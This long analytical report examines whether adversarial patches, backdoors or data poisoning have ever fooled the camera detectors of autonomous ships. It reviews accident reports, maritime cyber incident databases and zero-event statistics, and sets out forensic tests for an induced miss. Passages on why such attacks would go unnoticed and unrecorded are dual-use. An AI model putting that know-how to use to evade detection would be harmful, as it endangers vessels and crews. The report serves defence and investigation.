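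At least three explanations for the July collision fit the public evidence. The GARC's sensors may have missed the stalled boat. They may have detected it, but a communication failure may have kept the software from responding. Or the GARC may not have been using its sensors to avoid obstacles at that moment. The source's account fits the second explanation best. The GARC's logs could probably settle the matter, since they would show whether the Corsair ever appeared as a contact.

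Reuters reported nothing about object detection in this case, but the OECD's incident database entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing*, lists "Recognition/object detection" among the tasks of the AI system involved. This label is AI-generated and suggests a perception failure. Anyone who counted detector failures from such labels would include this case without evidence.

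### A crowded harbor and an extended mission

Two other reports to CHIRP concern planning. *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes a USV and its support vessel leaving a fuel jetty just as many sailing boats were entering the harbor. The yachts surrounded them, and neither vessel could maneuver safely. CHIRP blames the traffic and the planning, and mentions no fault in the USV's sensors. Even perfect object detection would not have given the vessels room to maneuver.

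In the other case, CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, managers extended a survey mission for commercial reasons despite the marine team's concern about worsening weather. The vessel capsized in a busy area on its way back to port. CHIRP asks whether the managers accepted more risk because nobody was on board. If so, removing the crew from a vessel could increase the danger to others nearby, even though it protects the crew.

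Both reports leave out the vessels' names and give little technical detail. This makes it easier for people to report mistakes, but outsiders can't check the accounts against other evidence. In the near miss, the USV may have been under manual control, in which case its detector would not have affected its actions.

### Causes compared

The table treats CHIRP's collision report and the Iceni Legend accident as one case.

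| Case | Reported cause | Could a detector have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| VICAR 602, August 2024 | Procedure: anti-collision system off for a test | Not with the system off |
| Lake Erie, August 2024 | Procedure: passive monitoring; the other boat could not easily see the USV | Not with the cameras off |
| Navy towing accident, June 2025 | Software failure and human error: accidental engine command | No |
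| Navy collision, July 2025 | Software failure and human error, according to an unnamed source | Unknown |
| Iceni Legend and X18, September 2025 | No official finding yet; CHIRP blames the other vessel's lookout | Unknown |
| Harbor near miss | Procedure: departure into dense traffic | Probably not |
| Capsized survey vessel | Procedure: mission extended in bad weather | No |

Therefore, none of the seven cases is known to have involved a detector error, and no one is known to have examined any of them for tampering with a detector.

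In five of the seven cases, the lack of a recorded attack matters little, because deceiving a detector would not explain the accident. On Lake Erie, for example, the cameras were off, so a patch on the motorboat could not have deceived them. Only the Navy collision and the one at Greater Gabbard could have involved a detector error, whether accidental or caused by an attack, and nothing in the public accounts of either points to an attacker. But these two also have the least official information about their causes.

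The cases show that ordinary failures of procedure and monitoring already cause accidents. Better supervision would probably prevent more collisions than a detector that resists adversarial patches, though this may change as more vessels steer themselves using cameras.

Safety investigators could find an attack, since their job is to establish causes, but MAIB by law investigates only to prevent future accidents and does not determine liability. Investigators would need some reason to suspect tampering, as well as evidence that most vessels may not keep.

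### Telling an induced miss from a natural one

Suppose an autonomous ship hits a steel workboat with a brightly colored panel on its side. The ship's radar had tracked the workboat, but the camera's detector had not reported it. The cause might be glare, a poorly trained model, an adversarial patch, a backdoor in the model or altered video. An investigator would need several kinds of records to tell which.

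| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw frames from the camera | Whether the boat was visible, and what was on its hull |
| The frames the detector received | Whether someone altered the video on the way |
| The exact model, threshold and fusion settings | Whether the same images produce the same miss again |
| All boxes and scores, including low ones | Whether the detector almost found the boat |
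| Radar, AIS and position data | Whether other sensors reported the boat, and where |
| Training data and its sources | Whether someone planted a trigger |
| Network and access logs | Whether an intruder reached the computers |

The investigator would first run the saved frames through the saved model. If the logged score for the boat was 0.12 and the model gives 0.12 again, the miss is reproducible. A slight difference could come from rounding on another processor. A large difference would suggest that the saved frames, the model or the settings differ from those the ship used.

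The next step is to change one thing at a time. Using image-editing software, the investigator could cover the panel with the color of the surrounding hull and run the detector again. Suppose the score rises from 0.12 to 0.81. The panel then probably contributed to the miss, but covering any part of the boat might have raised the score. To check this, the investigator could make $k$ control images, each with an area of the same size covered somewhere else on the boat. If $b$ of them raise the score at least as much as covering the panel did, then

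$$p = \frac{b + 1}{k + 1}$$

is a rough measure of how easily an arbitrary edit could produce such a large change. With 99 control images and none that matches the panel's effect, $p$ is 0.01. The investigator should repeat the test on frames from well-separated moments in the approach.

Even a clear result would not prove an attack, because a company logo or a striped tarpaulin might confuse a detector by accident. Proving intent would require other evidence, such as a close resemblance to known adversarial patches, sightings of the same pattern near other ships that had the same trouble, or an owner who can't explain why the pattern is there.

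If glare caused the miss, covering the panel should make little difference, while reducing the glare in the image might restore the detection. But Reifschneider found that severe glare and spray made patches more effective, so an investigator who found glare in the frames would still have to test the panel.

A backdoor would give a similar result in the panel test, because covering the trigger also restores the detection. The investigator could then run the same frames through another supplier's detector. If that detector finds the boat, the fault is more likely to be specific to the ship's model. An unintended weakness could also be specific to one model, so the investigator would need the training data to distinguish it from a backdoor. If the supplier kept no record of where its images came from, the investigator may be unable to determine which it was.

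If the camera stores its own copy of each frame, an investigator can check for altered video by comparing those copies with the frames the detector received. Without the camera's copies, a carefully altered frame could look genuine.

### What vessels record

International rules require a voyage data recorder, the counterpart of an aircraft's black box, on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage that sail internationally. IMO's standard covers position, speed, heading, bridge audio, the radar picture, AIS data, and rudder and engine orders. The recorder must keep at least the last 48 hours of data in its protected capsules and 30 days in its long-term storage.

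These data would help an investigator show that the workboat was there and that radar had detected it. The standard doesn't require camera frames, detector scores or the model version, so a ship could meet it in full and still lose the evidence needed to identify a patch. Small USVs such as X18 are far too small to be required to carry a recorder.

Even crewed vessels can lack the usual data. In *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*, the NTSB recommended voyage data recorders or equivalent equipment for the Coast Guard's cutters, because vessel data and bridge audio would have given investigators more information about the collision. According to Swanson's list, none of the NTSB's six recommendations after the Lake Erie accident was for operators of uncrewed vessels to record their camera footage.

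An uncompressed color image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels takes up about 25 megabytes, so a camera recording ten per second would fill about 21.5 terabytes a day. Compressing the video to 20 megabits per second reduces this to a manageable 216 gigabytes, but can also remove evidence. In the Plymouth experiments, JPEG compression greatly weakened attacks that spread faint changes over the image, so a detector given the compressed recording might find a boat that it had missed at sea. If the ship had also logged the detector's original scores, an investigator would at least see the discrepancy.

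A vessel could instead keep the last ten minutes of raw frames, about 150 gigabytes per camera, and save them permanently after an impact, a sudden maneuver or a disagreement between radar and camera. It could keep compressed video and detector scores for the rest of the voyage. This would cover most collisions, but if neither the camera's detector nor the radar finds a kayak, a near miss might not trigger a save, and the paddler may be the only person who knows what happened.

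An accident can also cause the loss of data stored only on the vessel. X18's wreck is still on the seabed, along with anything it stored only on board. A disabled USV may drift away, and CHIRP notes an IMO decision that state-funded rescue services do not have to recover unmanned vessels. Sending raw video ashore would require a very fast link, but detector scores and the model's version number take up little space. A USV could transmit them every few seconds, along with a small image of each new contact, so some evidence would survive if the vessel sank.

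## What incident records say about hostile interference

Lists of cyber incidents are a likely place to find a case in which someone deceived a working ship's detector, because their compilers, unlike accident investigators, look for hostile acts from the start. The lists include many cases of interference with navigation but none of a deceived detector. How strongly this suggests that no such attack has happened depends on which incidents the compilers accept and how they would hear of an attack.

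### Claims that no attack has happened

Lee and Lee made the claim most plainly in April 2023, when they remarked that nobody had yet experienced such attacks, but they cited no search to support it.

In *Cyberattacks on the Maritime Sector*, Symes, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2024) set out to review cyberattacks on autonomous vessels but found the literature "currently scarce", because the industry had only begun to use such vessels. They therefore studied attacks on conventional ships and shipping companies, and assumed that attackers would treat an autonomous ship in much the same way. From 76 documents they identified six techniques, including phishing, malware and flooding a network with traffic, but none that involves deceiving a trained model.

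The review's search might have missed such a case anyway, because it used words such as "hacking" and "cyberattack" but did not cover adversarial patches or object detection. The review deals mainly with vessels other than autonomous ships, although its abstract can sound like a record of attacks on autonomous ships because it describes them as fairly easy to breach and mentions vessels left "dead in the water".

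The Plymouth researchers have written about real attacks on AI in more general terms. In their 2023 red-teaming paper, Walter and colleagues called the real-world threat "poorly understood", mainly because researchers had tested attacks in laboratories. In 2025, Walter and colleagues wrote that many of the concerns "have already materialised", including attacks on autonomous vehicles. They don't say whether criminals or researchers carried out those attacks. Two well-known examples that Reifschneider cites were experiments. In one, stickers made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and in the other, patches on a road made a commercial lane-centering system steer out of its lane.

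None of these authors reports an attack on a working ship's detector, but none describes searching incident records for one either.

### What the collections accept

*A Retrospective Analysis of Maritime Cyber Security Incidents* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2021) describes each of 46 incidents from 2010 to 2020. They include malware on drilling rigs, ransomware at ports and cruise lines, and false satellite positions, but none concerns an object detector.

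Meland and colleagues' criteria for including an incident would have excluded many attacks on detectors. They listed only real, successful attacks that directly affected a core maritime system and had a significant impact on the industry, and they left out experiments by researchers. A collision staged by researchers, like the one at Plymouth, would not qualify, and neither would a patch that hid a boat for ten seconds without harming anyone. The list also ends in 2020, when there were few autonomous ships to attack.

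The Maritime Cyber Attack Database (MCAD) is larger and more recent. Researchers at NHL Stenden University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands have compiled it since 2021. *How Did They get Aboard my Ship?* (Pijpker and McCombie, 2026) reports that it contains over 440 incidents dating back to 2001, of which 67 relate to vessels.

| Category of vessel incident in MCAD | Number | What it covers |
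|---|---|---|
| AIS or GPS spoofing | 25 | False positions or identities |
| Going dark | 15 | Ships that switch off their own AIS |
| GPS jamming | 12 | Radio noise that blocks satellite signals |
| Hacking | 6 | Intrusions into computers or communications |
| Ransomware | 4 | Malware that locks data until the victim pays |
| Other malware | 3 | Other harmful software |
| Other | 2 | Anything else |

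More than half of the 67 incidents involve false or blocked navigation signals. In another 15, the ship was hiding from others, so the total overstates the number of attacks on ships.

MCAD has no category for attacks on detectors. They would probably be filed under "hacking" or "other", which together contain eight incidents. Pijpker and McCombie describe two that seem to belong there, and neither involved a detector. In one, activists disrupted the communications of oil tankers. In the other, a sailor aboard the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman stole personal data from a US Navy database ashore. The paper doesn't list the others individually, so one could be a detector attack, but the paper would probably have mentioned the first such attack on a ship because it would be remarkable.

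MCAD defines an incident as a malicious attack "with a cyber element", by a particular attacker, with significant impact on a victim. A printed panel on a hull might not count as cyber, because the person who displays it doesn't break into anything. Failure to identify the attacker would be less of an obstacle to inclusion. *An Open-Source Database of Cyberattacks on the Maritime Transportation System* (2024), which describes MCAD when it held about 290 incidents, lists the attacker's country as an essential detail. But the compilers knew that country in only 181 cases, so they evidently accept incidents without it.

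The same paper describes another collection, ADMIRAL, which had 459 publicly disclosed maritime incidents from 1980 to 2024. ADMIRAL gives fewer details and doesn't always name its sources, which makes unusual cases harder to check.

A full check of the claim that no attack has been recorded would also have to cover three general collections. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm or near harm involving AI. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage. MITRE ATLAS, an American catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks. Any of them could contain a patch attack that involved no break-in. Someone would have to read each apparent match, because some may be demonstrations and the OECD's automatic labels can mislead, as they did with the US Navy collision.

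Incident totals also depend heavily on who compiles them. *Evaluating Vessel Cyberattacks*, by McCombie, Pijpker and Hassing, counts 80 publicly reported maritime attacks in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The Korean security firm CYTUR counts 408 and 828, according to Kiprinform. CYTUR's figure for 2025 is 16 times as high, and its count rose from 2024 while the other fell. CYTUR uses its own monitoring platform, which may record events that never become public, and a firm that sells security also benefits from a high count. The public count for 2025 may still rise as more cases come to light. Neither series gives a reliable rate of attacks on ships, let alone on detectors.

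### False and blocked navigation signals

Interference with satellite navigation has affected far more ships than there are database entries. In one of the 46 incidents listed by Meland and colleagues, 280 ships had to return to port in South Korea in 2016 after trouble with their navigation systems. In another, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea reported in 2017 that their equipment placed them 32 kilometers from their true positions. In 2018, a ship in the same area lost its true position four times in three days, for up to half an hour at a time, while its equipment placed it on land.

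Ships still face signal manipulation linked to states in the Strait of Hormuz and the Baltic Sea, according to SC Media's report on CYTUR's findings. The number of vessel incidents of all kinds in MCAD rose from 7 in 2001–2015 to 60 in 2016–2025, or from about one every two years to six a year. Some of the rise may come from closer attention, since Meland and colleagues note that cyber incidents have become more likely to make the news.

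Even a famous case can be uncertain. In July 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards seized the British-flagged tanker Stena Impero in the Strait of Hormuz. According to Pijpker and McCombie, GPS spoofing gave the ship a wrong position and it strayed into Iranian waters, where the Guards could seize it. They cite reports that Iran, Russia or both sent the false signals.

Meland and colleagues' list covers 2019 but omits the Stena Impero without explaining why. They tried to confirm each incident through several independent sources, so they may have found the evidence for spoofing too weak, or they may not have come across the claim. Pijpker and McCombie's own table dates the incident to 2018. Specialists differ even over a tanker whose seizure made headlines around the world, so they would have much more trouble with a brief detection failure on a small survey vessel.

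Jamming and spoofing interfere with a radio receiver rather than a trained detector, although a wrong position can still mislead an autonomous ship. The cases show that some attackers, often suspected to be states, have suitable radio equipment and are willing to endanger civilian navigation. The cases provide no evidence that these attackers are skilled or interested in machine learning.

These incidents were also unusually easy to notice. A crew can tell when its reported position is 32 kilometers off, and 20 crews with the same complaint are hard to ignore. A 200-meter error on a single ship with nobody on the bridge could pass as a technical fault. Public records of spoofing therefore probably overrepresent crude attacks that affect many ships. An adversarial patch, by contrast, affects only cameras that have it in view.

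### Explosive boats disguised as fishing craft

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with uncrewed boats full of explosives. Reifschneider, citing security analysts' reports, describes converted patrol boats, purpose-built craft and fishing boats. One converted patrol boat reached 45 knots with a 454-kilogram warhead. In confirmed attacks, the Houthis used fishing boats as camouflage, because similar boats sail along that coast every day. Some boats carried dummies that made them look crewed.

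A boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in seven and a half minutes, so a disguise that delays recognition by two minutes uses up more than a quarter of the time a ship has to respond.

There is no sign that any of these attackers meant to deceive a trained detector. The disguise works on people with binoculars. A detector that labeled a converted fishing boat "fishing boat" would be correct, and the mistake would be to assume that the boat was harmless. The dummies are closer to an attack on a detector, because labeling a dummy as a person would be wrong, but they too were presumably meant to fool people.

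These attacks are better evidence of motive than most of the signal interference. They show that an armed group expects its targets to judge boats by their appearance and will disguise its own to get closer. If software took over the lookout, the same group would have a reason to learn what deceives software. For now, a real fishing boat and a few dummies may be enough to deceive both a crew and a camera.

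### How an attack can fail to reach the record

An attack on a detector becomes a public case only if someone notices that something went wrong, recognizes it as deliberate, reports it outside the organization and publishes it.

Attacks are easiest to notice when the attacker wants attention. Ransomware, which attackers reveal in order to demand payment, made up 53% of the MCAD incidents with a known method in the 2024 paper. A backdoor in a detector is most useful while nobody knows about it. Meland and colleagues describe two intrusions that were also meant to stay secret. In one, smugglers used the port of Antwerp's cargo tracking system undetected for two years. In the other, attackers spent two years copying information about a Greek shipping company's vessels and routes. Both intrusions left traces on computers throughout that time, whereas a boat carrying an adversarial patch might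 be in view for only a couple of minutes.

Equipment checks may not detect hostile interference. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, explains that international rules require an alarm when part of a ship's integrated bridge system fails, but a degraded sensor does not count as a failure. Built-in tests tend to miss the degradation, and error-correcting software can hide the symptoms. An experienced officer may still sense that something is wrong, but Wright expects uncrewed vessels to be worse at this. An adversarial patch would be even harder to notice, because the camera would be working properly.

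Recognizing the failure as an attack is also difficult. Wright trained software to identify different kinds of sensor degradation, and reports that it reliably detected rain, fog, physical obstructions and electromagnetic interference in tests on a research vessel. The software could help distinguish bad weather from a damaged or blocked camera, but it would probably not reveal an adversarial patch, because a patch leaves the image as sharp as before.

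Missing evidence also makes ordinary cyberattacks harder to recognize. According to Meland and colleagues, ransomware on a ship's office computers usually wipes the data and leaves little for investigators. The 2016 interference off South Korea affected 280 ships, but those who blamed North Korea had no firm evidence. If a detector misses one boat, the operator has even less reason to suspect an attack and may record the miss as a software fault or human error.

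An operator who suspects an attack may keep quiet. Meland and colleagues write that the industry has had little incentive to disclose incidents. They found additional incidents in anonymized data from a Norwegian war-risk insurer and the Norwegian Maritime Cyber Resilience Centre. As far as they know, only a few of these had appeared in open reports.

Surveys also suggest that many attacks go unpublished. The International Institute of Marine Surveying (IIMS) reports that 44% of industry professionals said their organization had suffered a cyberattack in the previous three years. If this held for just 1,000 maritime organizations, it would mean at least 440 attacks. McCombie and colleagues count 223 publicly reported attacks from 2023 through 2025. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a respondent may count a phishing email that did no damage, and two respondents may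 work for the same organization.

Employees who want to report an incident may have nowhere to do so. The MCAD team has turned away people who asked to report anonymously, because it could not guarantee that their identities would stay secret. According to the 2024 paper, such employees may fear breaking company policy or a nondisclosure agreement. A navy has another reason to stay silent, because other enemies would learn what works if it admitted that someone had deceived its drone boat.

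Meland and colleagues doubt that many incidents as serious as those on their list remain hidden, because such incidents are usually too big to conceal. That is plausible for a port closure or the loss of a cruise line's booking system, but much less so for a near miss between a USV and a boat, which may leave no damage and only one witness.

Attackers sometimes report their own attacks. In March 2025, Lab Dookhtegan, a group that opposes the Iranian government, said it had disrupted communications on more than 100 oil tankers linked to Iran, and the security company Cydome then reported the claim. Someone who deceived a ship's detector to make a political point would probably publicize it too, so the lack of any known claim is some evidence against attacks of that kind. It provides little evidence about attackers who hope to use the same weakness again.

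Finally, the compilers must find a published account. MCAD relies on public sources, mainly in English and Dutch, and its team has limited time to search. The team hopes to use AI translation to reduce the language bias, which matters for autonomous ships because much of their development is in East Asia. The compilers could easily miss a short report in a Japanese or Korean local newspaper about a ferry that turned for no apparent reason, even if a later investigation found a deliberate cause.

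### Attacks on machine learning in other industries

Attacks on trained models do happen outside laboratories, although none has been recorded at sea. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that both evasion and poisoning occur in practice, though less often than other security incidents. They wrote that theirs was the first published estimate of such incidents that the media had not covered.

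Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier study with similar findings, in which 15 interviews with practitioners produced evidence of "rudimentary" attacks on AI. In another study, poisoning was the greatest concern among 28 organizations, but that is not evidence that any of them had experienced it.

A follow-up, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared the attacks that researchers study with how companies use AI. It found that the six most studied attacks are all relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume generous access, such as control over a large share of the training data or permission to send a model many test images. The paper also notes that nobody knows how many systems in use are vulnerable to evasion or poisoning.

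No one can convert the survey results into an attack rate for ships, because the number of attacks and the number of systems exposed to them are both unknown.

Attacks may also be much easier and more rewarding in other industries. Spam filters were among the first trained models that researchers showed how to attack. A spammer can send thousands of variations of a message, see which ones arrive and profit from the few that do. Someone trying to fool a ship's detector with a patterned boat gets one attempt per passing ship, sees only whether the ship turns and risks being run over. The surveys therefore give reason to expect that someone would attack a ship's detector at some point, but they don't show that anyone has tried.

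### Cheaper ways to attack a ship

There may be no cases to find because attackers have easier methods. According to The Maritime Executive's account of CYTUR's report, hackers mainly want money and usually get in through phishing emails, unprotected wifi or infected USB drives. None of these methods requires knowledge of the ship's detector, and the same email can go to a thousand companies.

Haatainen (2026), in *Cyber security risk assessment of navigation sensors in maritime autonomous surface ships*, judges that attacks on a single navigation technology are "relatively easy and inexpensive". This master's thesis, based on published research and an interview with one academic, covers satellite navigation, AIS, radar, lidar, electronic charts and motion sensors. It doesn't cover cameras, so it can't show that deceiving a detector costs more than these attacks, but it supports the view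 that an attacker has several cheap alternatives.

Haatainen also concludes that disabling a ship's navigation would require attacking several technologies at once. This limits the argument that attackers have easier methods than deceiving the camera. A false satellite position alone might not cause a collision if the ship can still see and avoid other vessels, so an attacker who wants a collision may need to deceive the camera as well.

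How much an attacker gains by deceiving a detector depends on the attacker's goal. The first two columns of the table draw on recorded cases, and the third is an assessment based on the experiments and accidents described earlier.

| Attacker | Recorded method | What deceiving a detector might add |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who want ransom | Locked the data of ships, ports and companies | Very little, since a collision brings in no money |
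| Smugglers | Switched off AIS; broke into port cargo systems | A way past patrols that rely on cameras |
| Pirates | Used stolen route data to plan attacks | A closer approach before the alarm |
| States (suspected) | Jammed or falsified satellite signals | Damage to one chosen vessel that looks accidental |
| Armed groups | Disguised explosive boats | A later alarm, if software keeps the lookout |

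Lee and Lee's scenario of a tampered dataset can be compared with a real attack that helped pirates, which Meland and colleagues date to 2010–2011. Attackers entered a Greek shipping company's network through the wifi at its headquarters and took information about its vessels and routes, which was used to plan pirate attacks in the Gulf of Aden. Knowing where the ships would be was probably more useful to the pirates than a false label on a camera image would have been.

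Most of these attackers would gain more as more ships sail without a human lookout. Easier alternatives may also become less effective, for instance once AIS messages can be authenticated. Attackers' motives over the past decade may therefore not predict their motives over the next.

McCombie and colleagues consider cyberattacks on vessels a legitimate concern and argue that it is unrealistic to expect large numbers of documented incidents as proof. They accept that others should keep challenging this view because the data are so limited. Their argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that attacks occur. The databases would look the same whether attacks went unreported or nobody attempted them.

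Better monitoring could help tell these explanations apart. The MCAD team is developing honeynets, decoy networks that imitate ships and ports and record what intruders do, which don't depend on victims reporting attacks. Honeynets can show how often people try to break into a ship's systems, but they can't record a patterned hull passing a camera. To find such cases, operators would need to review saved images from moments when radar and camera disagreed, and publish how many cases they reviewed and how many looked deliberate.

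## What can be inferred from zero recorded attacks

Zero recorded attacks could mean that no attacks have happened or that none have been reported. But if people deceived ships' detectors every week and most cases became public, somebody would have recorded one by now. Researchers can use probability theory to turn this reasoning into an upper limit on how often attacks happen. The limit depends on how much autonomous vessels have sailed and what share of attacks become public, both of which are uncertain.

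### Attempts, success and harm

The risk from attacks depends on how often people try, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. Experiments such as Reifschneider's give some idea of the chance of success, and accidents give some idea of the harm. The absence of recorded attacks is evidence mainly about how often people try, because it provides no cases from which to calculate a success rate or an average loss. Even a highly effective adversarial patch would leave no record if nobody had used it.

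If failed attacks leave no trace, the absence of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none were attempted. Suppose a boat with a patterned hull passes 100 autonomous ships and fools the detectors on six of them. The people responsible for the other 94 have no reason to look at the footage. If one in twenty successful attempts becomes public, each attempt has a 0.3% chance of being recorded, and all 100 would probably leave no record.

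Analysts of terrorism often multiply the three quantities, which they call threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on protection. One difficulty is that attackers choose their targets, which links the quantities. Suppose a ship carries dangerous cargo for half the year. While the cargo is aboard, successful attacks come at a rate of 0.2 a year and each does $10 million of damage. Without the cargo, there are no successful attacks and one would do no damage. Multiplying the averages over the whole year, 0.1 attacks and $5 million of damage, gives $500,000 a year, which is half the true expected loss of $1 million.

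Multiplying the 95% upper limits for each quantity gives a more pessimistic result than the 95% limit the analyst intended, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. According to *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), if none of $n$ patients has had a complication, the risk per patient is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

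*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) re-examines an earlier example, in which none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent for medical imaging had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the result did not show that the new agent was as safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Across the series, the upper limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

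The rule also works for ships if attacks arrive independently and at a constant rate, $\lambda$ per vessel-year. The chance of no attack in $T$ vessel-years is then

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The chance of zero recorded attacks falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is 3.0, which gives an upper limit of $3/T$ on the rate $\lambda$. "95% confidence" means only that at any higher rate, zero recorded attacks would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the rate.

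If only a share $r$ of attacks becomes public, recorded attacks arrive at the lower rate $r\lambda$, and the limit rises to

$$\lambda < \frac{3}{rT}$$

Suppose autonomous vessels have sailed for 100 vessel-years without a recorded attack. If every attack becomes public, the upper limit on the attack rate is 0.03 per vessel-year, or one attack per vessel every 33 years. If only one in twenty becomes public, the limit is 0.6, or one attack per vessel every 20 months. The record would then be compatible with 30 attacks a year on a fleet of 50 vessels.

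Nobody appears to have published an estimate of $r$ for attacks on ships, but there are figures for car crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles on American roads and an estimated total of 382, so only about half of crashes are reported. About three quarters of injuries are. A dented car is much easier to notice than a detector that misses a boat for ten seconds, and operators have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. For ships, $r$ is therefore probably well below one half, but it is hard to say how far below.

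### How much autonomous vessels have sailed

Saildrone, an American company whose USVs run mainly on wind and solar power, reported that its vessels had spent 32,438 days at sea in the ten years since its first Pacific crossing, and had sailed 1,042,620 nautical miles (Saildrone, 2023). Those days add up to 89 vessel-years, close to the 100 in the example.

The fleet has since passed two million nautical miles, according to Saildrone's *6 Months, 92% Uptime*. The 2023 figures work out at about 11,700 miles per vessel-year. Four newer vessels that spent six months in the Baltic for the Danish navy averaged about 10,000 miles a year each. At those rates, two million miles would take 170 to 200 vessel-years. With perfect recording and no attacks, 200 vessel-years would give an upper limit of 0.015 attacks per vessel-year.

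However, much of this sailing may provide little evidence about attacks on detectors. Saildrone demonstrated machine learning in 2020, so its vessels may have carried no trained detector to deceive on earlier voyages, including a 196-day trip around Antarctica. A total for one company also excludes every other operator. XOcean's 31 USVs, for example, could add 31 vessel-years each year if they worked without a break.

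Large autonomous ships have very little operating time. The three Japanese ships that entered service between December 2025 and March 2026 had accumulated less than three vessel-years by early December 2026, even counting time in port. Three vessel-years without an attack would give an upper limit of one attack per ship per year if every attack became public, and 20 if one in twenty did.

Measuring exposure in vessel-years also treats a year in the Southern Ocean the same as a year in the Baltic. A patch works only if something carries it past a camera, so the number of close encounters would be a better measure of exposure to patches. Saildrone's four vessels in the Baltic detected more than 170,000 different vessels in six months, but they used long-range radar and AIS as well as onboard software, so many of the detected vessels probably never came close enough for a camera to make out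 a patch. If operators published the number of close passes, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the attack rate per pass.

### The probability that attacks happen at all

A limit on the rate doesn't show how likely it is that anyone attacks detectors. Geer (2015), writing about computer security, recalls a talk that imagined a member of the public replying to experts who predict a digital catastrophe that if it were that likely, it would have happened by now, and that each quiet day makes it more likely that it never will. Each quiet day does raise that probability, but the size of the increase depends on $r$.

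Bayes' rule gives the size. Suppose an assessor considers two possibilities equally likely before looking at the record. Either attacks come at a rate of 0.1 per vessel-year, or they never happen. If they never happen, a clean record is certain. After $T$ vessel-years without a recorded attack, the probability that they do happen is

$$P(\text{attacks} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{e^{-r\lambda T}}{e^{-r\lambda T} + 1}$$

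The table shows the result for 100 vessel-years, together with the limit from the rule of three. The rate of 0.1, the even starting odds and the values of $r$ are illustrations, not estimates.

| Recording probability $r$ | Recorded attacks expected at a rate of 0.1 | Probability that attacks happen | Upper limit on the rate, per vessel-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 48% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.6 |
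| 0.1 | 1 | 27% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.03 |

If only 1% of attacks become public ($r = 0.01$), the lack of recorded attacks lowers the assessor's probability that attacks happen from 50% to 48%. If half become public ($r = 0.5$), it almost rules out attacks at the supposed rate of 0.1, but not rarer ones. With a supposed rate of 0.01 and the same $r$, the probability that attacks happen is still 38%.

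An assessor who doesn't know $r$ should work through each plausible value and combine the results, rather than use the average. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. Using the average, 0.255, would lower the probability of attacks to 7%. Combining the two cases gives 31%, because a clean record is quite likely if attacks happen but almost none become public. The clean record is also evidence of poor recording, since in this example, if attacks do happen, there is a 99% chance that $r$ is 0.01.

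A single confirmed attack would establish that attacks happen, but with perfect recording over 100 vessel-years, it would raise the upper limit on their rate only from 0.03 to 0.047 per vessel-year.

The starting belief matters too. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues tried several starting beliefs meant to represent ignorance. After 167 patients without a reaction, these gave 95% upper limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. They recommend using existing knowledge. A doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that the risk was below 0.75%, would arrive at 0.11%.

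The paper also warns that caution can backfire, with an example from one author's family. A newborn girl was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the rule of three's upper limit as the false positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%; with the rate the paper considers most reasonable, it was 5.3%. An investigator could make a similar mistake after a collision. A deliberately high estimate of how often glare blinds a detector may be prudent for judging the ship's safety, but it makes an attack look less likely as the cause of a particular missed detection.

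### Why good experience proves so little about rare failures

Engineers have debated for decades whether running without failures can show that software is safe. The debate is mostly about accidental failures, but it's relevant to attacks because it shows how little a record with no failures can prove, even when nearly every failure would be recorded.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

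$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half, so a failure-free period has an even chance of being followed by another of the same length. After 89 vessel-years without a recorded attack, the formula gives an even chance that the first recorded attack will come within the next 89. A fleet of 136 vessels constantly at sea would accumulate 89 vessel-years in less than eight months. This forecast doesn't depend on $r$, because it concerns only attacks that become public.

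The same formula shows why testing can't establish extreme reliability. An observer with no other knowledge would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting a 50% chance of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer has to believe almost from the start that the system meets the requirement.

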